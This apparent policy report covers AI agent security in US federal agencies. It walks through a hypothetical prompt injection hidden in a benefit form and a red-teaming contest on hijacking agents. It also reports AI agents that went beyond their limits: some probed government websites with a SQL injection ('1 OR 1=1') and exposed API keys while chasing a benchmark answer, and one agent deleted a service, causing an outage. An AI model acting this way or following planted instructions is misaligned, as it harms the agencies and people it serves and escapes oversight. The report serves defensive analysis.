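The clearest civilian example is the Food and Drug Administration, which announced agentic AI for all employees on December 1, 2025. Employees can choose to use it to help with tasks such as reviewing products before they go on sale, planning inspections and managing meetings. It runs in a government cloud, and the models do not train on what staff enter or on data that companies submit.

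The FDA released the agents but treated them partly as an experiment. A spokesperson called the tool "exploratory" and said the agents do not make regulatory decisions, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews*. The FDA also ran a two-month contest for staff to build agents. It said that more than 70 percent of staff used Elsa, its earlier chatbot, but gave no such figure for agents. Auditors have rated the security program of the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services, "not effective" for six years in a row.

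Other announcements describe plans. GovCIO Media's *Beyond Automation* reported that Veterans Affairs was "looking to bring" in agentic AI, which does not show that VA has agents in use.

| Deployment | Who can use it | Status in public sources |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Designer on GenAI.mil | All 3 million Defense personnel | Working, with 1.1 million sessions by mid-April 2026 |
| Frontier models on secret and top secret networks | Not stated | Planned as of September 2026 |
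| FDA agent tools | All FDA employees | Available since December 2025, "exploratory" |
| Veterans Affairs agents | Not stated | Planned |

Most civilian AI is also at an early stage. Among use cases in the 2025 federal inventory that listed a deployment stage, nearly 60 percent were pilots or not yet deployed, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Chatbots are much more widespread. More than three-quarters of the largest agencies reported giving a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to an OMB official cited in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

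The inventory is a poor measure of the number of agents. It leaves out the Defense Department, which has most of the known ones, and an agency could make a single entry for a tool that its staff have used to build 5,000 agents.

### Why an agent is harder to secure than a chatbot

An AI agent may read a letter, log in to a database and send a reply before anyone checks its work, whereas a caseworker who uses a chatbot reads its answer before deciding what to do. A hidden instruction in the letter that would only have distorted a chatbot's summary can therefore cause an agent to leak data or make a wrong payment.

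The danger comes from combining credentials, outside material and the power to act. An agent that reads strangers' email but can't open records has no records to leak, and one that can open every record but reads only text written by staff is also safer, although a dishonest employee could still misuse it. An agent that deals with the public by itself usually needs all three.

Ordinary access controls are a poor defense against hijacked agents because they check who is making a request, not why. A hijacked agent uses its own valid login, so a request caused by a planted instruction looks the same to the database as one caused by a caseworker.

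Agencies also have to decide whose identity an agent should use. If it uses an employee's account, the logs may not show whether the person or the agent opened a file. If it has its own service account, that account may have more access than the employee directing it. When a team shares an agent, an attacker who took over its builder's account might be able to change the agent for the whole team.

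Defense and intelligence agencies are having to rethink how they apply zero trust because AI agents may need broad access to data, tools and systems. Doug Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, said in August 2026 that the government may need "digital birth certificates" for agents, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and allied agencies stressed identity and access control in their guidance on agents, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *CISA and Global Cyber Agencies Push Identity-First Security Model for Agentic AI*.

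Much of the government's advice on securing agents is still at an early stage. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models at NIST, asked the public for examples and best practices in a Federal Register notice (2026). Comments closed on March 9, and within days or weeks Defense personnel were building thousands of agents.

An agent with broad permissions can also do damage without an attacker. Breaking Defense recounted a Financial Times report that an Amazon agent called Kiro had deleted a software service to upgrade it. The agent did not need a person's approval, and the outage lasted 13 hours.

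### A benefit form with a hidden instruction

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI agent to process application forms sent by email. The agent reads each form, finds and updates the applicant's record, and replies with a list of missing documents. One form contains text a person would not notice, telling the agent to collect other applicants' records and include them in its reply.

In the worst setup, the agent has one account that can open every record and send email to anyone. If the model follows the instruction, no other safeguard stops the attack. The login is valid, the email leaves from an official address, and the caseworker may see only a note that the agent has processed the form.

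Four safeguards could limit the harm, each at a different point:

| Safeguard | How it works here | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of data | One model reads the form but cannot use records or email. It passes on only set fields, such as name and income, which ordinary software checks. | The form can still put false details in those fields. |
| Limited permissions | For each form, the agent can open only that applicant's record. | The agent can still damage that record. |
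| Human approval | A caseworker sees the full reply and its attachments before it goes out. | A tired caseworker may approve it without looking. |
| Logging | The office can see which records the agent opened and what it sent. | The first leak has already happened. |

Allowing the agent to email only the address in the applicant's record would not stop this attack, because the attacker is an applicant and his own address is on file. The limit on which records the agent can open does stop it, even if the model is completely fooled, because ordinary software enforces that limit.

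If a caseworker approves an action based on the agent's own description of it, a hijacked agent may describe a leak as a routine reply. Ordinary software should therefore show the caseworker the actual recipient, text and attachments.

A more modest attack is harder to stop. The hidden text might only tell the agent to record a lower income, so that the applicant qualifies for more money. Narrow permissions would not help, and the log would look normal, because the agent would open the right record, change a field it is supposed to change, and reply to the right person. The office would have to compare the entry with the form, or with wage data from another source, as it should already do to catch applicants who lie.

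### How often testers can hijack an agent

CAISI's early experiments led it to conclude in early 2025 that evaluations must adapt, because a system that resists known attacks may be vulnerable to new ones. It also concluded that letting an attacker try several times gives a more realistic result, and advised looking at results for individual tasks as well as the average, since an agent could resist most attacks and still fail at the task that matters most.

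The best public figures with government involvement come from a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), co-written by CAISI staff, reports that the contest's 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models.

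The organizers built 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools such as email or financial software, in 15 it wrote code, and in eight it operated a computer through the screen. Each scenario had an ordinary task, a place where the attacker could insert text, and a harmful action the attacker wanted the agent to take. In one, an assistant was checking a user's email for urgent messages, and the attacker's goal was to make it mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and leave the notice out of its summary.

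A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios, an AI judge also had to find that the agent's final answer gave the user no clue that anything was wrong. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2 percent of attempts. They succeeded against every model at least once, at rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

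Even the lowest rate is a problem for an agency that accepts email from anyone, because an attacker can keep trying. The table is based on the assumption that each attempt has the same chance of success and does not affect the others.

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts needed for at least an even chance | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 139 | 39 percent |
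| 3.2 percent | 22 | 96 percent |
| 8.5 percent | 8 | Over 99.9 percent |

These results are not forecasts for a real agency. Participants could see the conversation before the attack, knew which action to aim for, and could watch how the agent responded. A stranger emailing a benefits office would know much less, and Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. But participants varied in skill, and a few had a disproportionate influence on the results, so a determined expert might do better than the average.

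The contest tested models with few of the protections an agency could add. The models dated from 2025, and most ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the tests may not reflect how agencies run agents now. GenAI.mil uses Gemini, but the Pentagon's version and its safeguards may differ from what the participants attacked, so the 8.5 percent figure doesn't apply to it.

The comparison between models is probably more useful than the rates themselves. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that models differed sharply in their resistance to attack, and that more capable models were not always more resistant. Attacks that beat the most resistant models were especially likely to work on less resistant ones, but not the other way around. CAISI had also found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading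 US models. An agency can therefore lower its risk by choosing a more resistant model, but no model tested would have made it safe to give an agent unlimited access.

Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, and has started a larger one on complete commercial agent products, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Results from complete products should be more useful to agencies because they also reflect the safeguards around the model. No government tester seems to have published hijacking rates for an agent that a federal agency runs.

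### Who approves what agents do

Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington in October 2026 that he thought keeping a person in the loop for the department's AI tasks was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore." He wanted the tools to do the work and then report back to staff.

According to Will, Rojas wanted agents to have minimal privileges, and would let them run without human supervision only where an agency had good risk management, had analyzed its networks and had a strong "demilitarized zone," a buffer between its internal network and the internet. Continuous monitoring would catch problems. These conditions are reasonable, and limited privileges protect an agency even when staff are too busy to check every action.

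But auditors have doubted whether his own department meets such conditions. In May the department's inspectors found that most of its listed AI uses had no ATO, and in November GAO still wanted it to finish identifying who and what uses its systems. Monitoring is much less reliable without that information.

Rojas's approach also has a legal limit, because OMB requires human oversight of high-impact AI. The Agriculture Department could let an agent sort help-desk requests by itself, but it must have people oversee tools that help decide who gets benefits, even if it is short of staff.

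Officials from other agencies gave different answers at the same conference:

- **Customs and Border Protection.** Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser, supported keeping humans in the loop. He compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, and said that whoever hands it over is responsible for the consequences.
- **National Institutes of Health.** Joe Croghan said his office was building a system for applying policies on data and spending to its AI tools, because waiting would make the job "like herding cats."
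- **National Nuclear Security Administration.** Bill Watkins said the agency uses only specific models and monitors them continuously, so that it can trust what they produce.
- **Library of Congress.** Natalie Buda Smith said staff often propose more AI experiments than her team can support. The library limits the number so that each one gets help.
- **State Department.** Gray Barrett said new foreign service officers learn the rules for using AI in their training.

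Only Phogat directly contradicted Rojas. The others described ways to control AI before anyone has to approve its actions, such as restricting models or training users. These measures would reduce the load on human reviewers but would not replace them where a mistake could seriously hurt someone.

The staff time needed for approval depends on what people have to approve. Suppose the benefits office gets 2,000 forms a day and its agent takes three actions on each. If staff spent a minute on every action, they would need 100 hours a day, or 12 to 13 people. Rojas would be right that few offices could afford this, and people who click "approve" hundreds of times a day soon stop paying attention. But if ordinary software handled the routine actions and sent staff only the 5 percent that change a payment or release someone's records, about three people could spend five minutes on each.

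Little public information exists on how well human review works now. Das and colleagues found that agencies' entries in the federal inventory often named who could review or correct an AI tool's output, but rarely explained how that person weighed it against other evidence. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information on managing risk. The reviews may be better than the documentation suggests, but agencies have given outsiders little reason to assume so.

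Agencies may also lack people who understand the tools. Brookings counted 318 federal job postings in 2024 that mentioned AI skills, but only 160 for full-time jobs requiring AI expertise from the start of 2025 to its April 2026 report. The government dismissed many recently hired workers in 2025, and Brookings thought they probably included some AI specialists.

### GAO's policy options

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity*, a broad assessment of AI in cyberattacks and defense published on November 20, 2026, lists 16 options for policymakers. GAO calls them a menu of alternatives, so agencies do not have to adopt any. The options concern AI tools for cybersecurity, such as an agent that blocks suspicious network traffic, but several would make as much sense for an agent that handles benefit forms.

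Agencies could require human authorization for consequential actions that an AI tool starts. This is narrower than keeping a person in the loop for everything, and it could fit with Rojas's plan if agencies defined "consequential" well. That is difficult because some actions that look routine, such as changing an applicant's mailing address, could send the next check to a thief.

GAO also suggests more research on identity management for agents, meaning ways to establish which agent is acting, for whom and with what permissions. It lists this as a research gap, which suggests that agencies can't buy a finished solution, but they can take basic steps now. The benefits office could give its agent a separate account, record which employee is responsible for it, and close the account when nobody uses the agent anymore. The Pentagon has hundreds of thousands of agents, many with few sessions,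 so removing unused ones might be its easiest improvement.

The third relevant option is a "deterministic" fallback for critical functions. Deterministic software follows strict rules and gives predictable results, while generative AI can give different answers to the same input. GAO's definition of a fallback also includes manual procedures. The benefits office might keep an older program that reads only the standard boxes on the form and have staff handle the rest.

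A fallback makes the other safeguards easier to use. If an office can still process forms without its agent, an official who suspects that someone has hijacked the agent can switch it off at once. The office could also take the agent offline to meet CISA's three-day patch deadline. But a manual fallback needs staff who know how to do the work, and an agency that adopts agents because it has lost those people may have nothing to fall back on. GAO separately lists sustaining staff skills as an option.

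GAO's strictest suggestion is to restrict autonomous and unpredictable AI in consequential functions until someone certifies it. This would prevent some of the worst mistakes, but it would slow adoption while the White House wants agencies to move faster. It is also unclear what a certifier would measure. GAO reports that there are no widely accepted criteria for judging how well generative AI attacks or defends computer systems, and the hijacking contests show that tests can quickly go out of date.

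### Has anyone compromised a federal agency's AI?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker hijacking a federal agency's own AI agent, stealing the agent's credentials or breaking into one of the agency's AI tools. In GAO's two recent examples of AI in cyberattacks, the attackers used AI themselves, and GAO does not describe the targets as government AI systems. In one, from June 2026, attackers used AI agents to help their malware evade security products. In the other, from February, a low-skilled attacker used commercial AI services to exploit weak and stolen passwords.

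The lack of reports is some evidence that agencies have not suffered a large, obvious attack of this kind. Staff had used the Pentagon's agents in more than a million sessions by April, and a failure that disrupted operations or exposed thousands of files would have been hard to keep secret. The lack of reports also fits what is known about the deployments, since many agents do narrow tasks and much civilian AI is still in testing.

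It is weak evidence about smaller or quieter attacks. The contest showed that a hijacked agent can finish its task, give the user a normal-looking answer and never mention the harmful action. If an agent sent out one wrong file, the agency might treat it as a clerical error. Even if someone noticed the attack, it would be hard to find in the incident statistics, which have no category for AI.

Agencies also don't have to tell the public everything they find, and lesser incidents usually become public only as totals. A lack of public reports is therefore weak evidence that no attacks have succeeded. If each successful attack had a one in 10 chance of becoming public, there would be a 35 percent chance that nobody outside government had heard of any of the first 10.

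An agency's lack of reported hijackings would mean more if it kept detailed logs of its agents, searched them for signs of hijacking and let an inspector general check the results. Agencies could also test their agents directly. For example, the benefits office could send its agent several hundred forms containing harmless planted instructions, count how many the agent followed, and see whether the staff monitoring it noticed.

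## Outside AI agents on government websites and test networks

Agencies must also deal with AI agents run by others. In June 2026, agents that apparently came from OpenAI sent more than 200,000 requests to an Education Department website and tried a basic hack. In December the UK government reported that two of OpenAI's models had broken into a well-secured practice network without human help. Neither case involved an agency's own AI, but an intruder who takes over a network can often reach the AI tools that run on it.

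### What OpenAI disclosed

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. The agents had accessed Census Bureau data and public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026). OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used SEC credentials, seen nonpublic information or changed anything.

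Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was reviewing how its agents had used the internet during training and evaluation. Huamani and Burke reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) that most of the activity reviewed so far was routine research, in which agents read public pages to answer questions. The company was notifying organizations whose systems its agents might have affected, and said a notice did not necessarily mean there had been a security incident.

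The SEC and the Census Bureau do not seem to have commented publicly, so the account of what happened on their sites comes from OpenAI's own review.

### The attempt on the Education Department's site

Outside researchers, not OpenAI, reported the attempted hack. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, and its collaborators studied public data from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. The archive can fetch a web page on request, and agents had used this feature to send requests to other websites and collect the replies.

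On June 17 the agents sent more than 200,000 requests to the department's Civil Rights Data Collection, a website of school statistics, according to *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). That averages more than two requests a second over a full day.

The requests match a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark that tests how well AI can find obscure facts online. The question asks which of four southern states had the highest ratio of full-time school counselors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying in the 2017–18 school year. The agents requested data for that year, that type of bullying and those states. They were probably trying to score well on the question, and there is no sign that anyone told them to hack the site.

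In one request, the agents replaced the number that tells the database which state's figures to return with the text "1 OR 1=1." This is a SQL injection, an old attack on websites that insert visitors' input directly into database commands. Since 1 always equals 1, the altered command would match every row, including any that the site was supposed to filter out.

In the 40 seconds before this attempt, the agents had entered other odd values, including 0, -1, 999, a blank, and two states at once. Cable and colleagues could not tell why. Perhaps the agents were trying to get figures for several states in one request and turned to the attack when simpler methods failed, but nobody outside the company that ran them can check this without a record of their reasoning.

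The attempt failed, and the public accounts do not explain what stopped it. The department said it had found "no evidence of any impact to our website or databases." The standard defense is to write the site so that the database treats a visitor's text only as a value, never as part of a command. If the department's programmers did this, the attack would have failed no matter how often the agents repeated it. A filter in front of the site could also have blocked the request.

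Transluce told the department about the attempt on September 25, 100 days after it happened. The department's comments do not make clear whether its staff noticed anything in June. The agents went through the archive, so their requests probably appeared to come from Portugal rather than from OpenAI. Security staff could easily overlook one crude probe among 200,000 requests, but good monitoring should flag that many requests from a single source.

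The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is strong but not conclusive. More than 10,000 of the requests included a tag beginning with "oai," and 99.6 percent of those used settings that fit the benchmark question. But anyone can add a tag, and the injection request had none, although it was for 2017–18 data. OpenAI said it was reviewing Transluce's findings.

### Other government sites

Agents also searched the web for exposed API keys, the passcodes that let one program use another's service, and used them to get data from an FBI crime statistics site. The researcher Kenneth DeGraff told Fortune (2026) that one of the keys was on an obscure page of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Little harm followed because the FBI site publishes crime figures anyway. But an AI tool's service account may rely on a similar key, and if a contractor posted it online, a stranger could access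 private records.

The table sets out the best-documented cases.

| Website | What the agents did | Evidence that they were OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|
| Two SEC sites and Census Bureau data | Accessed public information | OpenAI's own statement |
| Education Department | Made over 200,000 requests and one failed SQL injection | "oai" tags in some requests |
| FBI crime statistics | Used exposed keys to get public data | DeGraff's research, as reported by Fortune |
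| Library and Archives Canada | Made 899 requests, 13 of them attempted attacks, while looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911 | Similar tactics, but Cable and colleagues do not confidently blame OpenAI |

Cable and colleagues also found agents probing the websites of the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and agencies in five states. Some of the probing broke the sites' usage rules, and Transluce could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI. The researchers found no case of agents obtaining nonpublic information.

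### How much the incident reveals about federal defenses

The Education Department's site passed an easy test, since the agents' SQL injection attempt was rudimentary and programmers have known how to prevent such attacks for many years. A skilled attacker would try many variations and look for other weaknesses, but no public account describes a hostile attacker in this case. Even a successful attack might have produced only more school statistics.

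The result is also poor evidence about the security of agencies' AI tools, because a department could be safe from SQL injection while its chatbot still followed instructions hidden in a letter.

If the site had been vulnerable, CISA's patch deadlines would probably not have helped, because a flaw in a website that a department built itself usually has no CVE number. The department would have to find the flaw by testing its own code.

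The agents' task seems to have been ordinary, which is worrying. An agent stuck on a research question might probe any site that has the answer, whereas agencies usually think of attackers as criminals or foreign spies with a reason to choose a particular target. As more people use agents, public websites will probably get many more of these attempts, and an agency's own agents could do the same to another agency.

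Former officials warned in August that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems without anyone intending it, as DiMolfetta noted in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (2026). The attempt on the Education site had already happened by then but was not yet public.

Private companies fared worse. OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its most capable models were responsible for a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman later called the attack the most severe event OpenAI had seen. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. These cases suggest the government sites escaped harm partly because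 the agents there were only looking for public facts.

### A practice network that fell every time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can break into computer networks. It builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, for practice attacks. On December 1, 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

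AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, working with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had none, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gave these results:

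| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 worth of computing. Its 12 successes in a row do not prove that it always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of the same result. Even at that rate, an attacker would have a 95 percent chance of at least one success in two attempts, for a few hundred dollars.

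AISI said the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do on its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer." In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. According to AISI, it succeeded in three of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. About seven months later, OpenAI's models completed a much harder range in every attempt.

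### Why a live agency would be different

AISI switched off the safeguards meant to stop customers from using the models for cyberattacks. It cautioned that the results do not reflect what the public versions would do. An ordinary customer would have to get around the safeguards first, and OpenAI might notice and close the account.

Zero Energy also had no active defenders, so GPT-6.2 Astra could work for 15 hours without anyone resetting a password, disconnecting a machine or calling for help. Security staff at a live agency might have caught it, but only if someone was watching. An attack that began at 6 p.m. and took the median time would finish at about 9:30 the next morning, and some agencies, such as the CFPB, have had gaps in their monitoring.

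A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. An outside attacker would first need to get that access, for example with a stolen password, so a real attack would probably take longer and cost more than the one in the test.

Other differences make a live agency easier to attack. AISI built its range recently and with care, whereas federal networks include unsupported systems, unlisted devices and incomplete cloud settings. An agency with alert staff and a poorly maintained network might do better or worse than Zero Energy. No public test seems to have tried one of these models against a real federal network.

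The test did not include an agency's AI tools either, but an attacker who controlled a network as fully as these models did could probably take over any AI tool running on it. Limiting the tool's permissions would help only if the attacker could not change those limits.

### Attacks that use AI

Official warnings became more urgent during 2026. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and cyberdefense within months. In September, Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued that AI favored attackers for the time being because defenders could not yet use it as freely. Software makers were issuing record numbers of patches, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

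On November 3, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. He said this was because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws at scale, not because AI had created new kinds of attack (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

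The two November statements are compatible. As of November 3, experts had still not seen exploitation grow in step with the number of newly found flaws, but attackers could have been using AI more often without causing a jump in total exploitation. Martin gave no count of the attacks, so it is hard to tell how large the rise was.

The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks," software that lets an AI model run hacking tools by itself. Security testers originally developed such frameworks to find weaknesses in their clients' systems. Attackers pair them with cheap open models or access bought from illicit resellers. The NCSC said the most prominent framework was Artex, which attackers reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

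The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. The frameworks work faster and search more thoroughly than people do, but they are noisy, so an organization that monitors its network has a good chance of spotting them. The NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier.

This suggests that US federal auditors have been checking useful things, since patches, login settings and lists of equipment are all part of good practice. But the auditors keep finding that agencies have not finished the work. The NCSC pointed out that attackers using AI can find in minutes a forgotten key or unprotected service that might once have gone unnoticed for years. An agency that takes three years to complete its software inventory therefore runs a greater risk than before.

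Good practice stops nearly all real attacks, even though OpenAI's models could break into a network that followed much of it. The likely explanation is that most attackers do not yet have models that strong without safeguards. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published after the AISI test, warned that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations."

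Open models, whose safeguards are easy to bypass, trail the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten, according to an AISI analysis described in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If the same lag applies to attacks as long and difficult as the one on Zero Energy, a model able to carry them out could be available for anyone to download between about March and June 2027. It might take longer, because the lag on shorter tasks may not apply to a 15-hour attack. Even so, few agencies could replace an old system or rebuild a monitoring team in that time.
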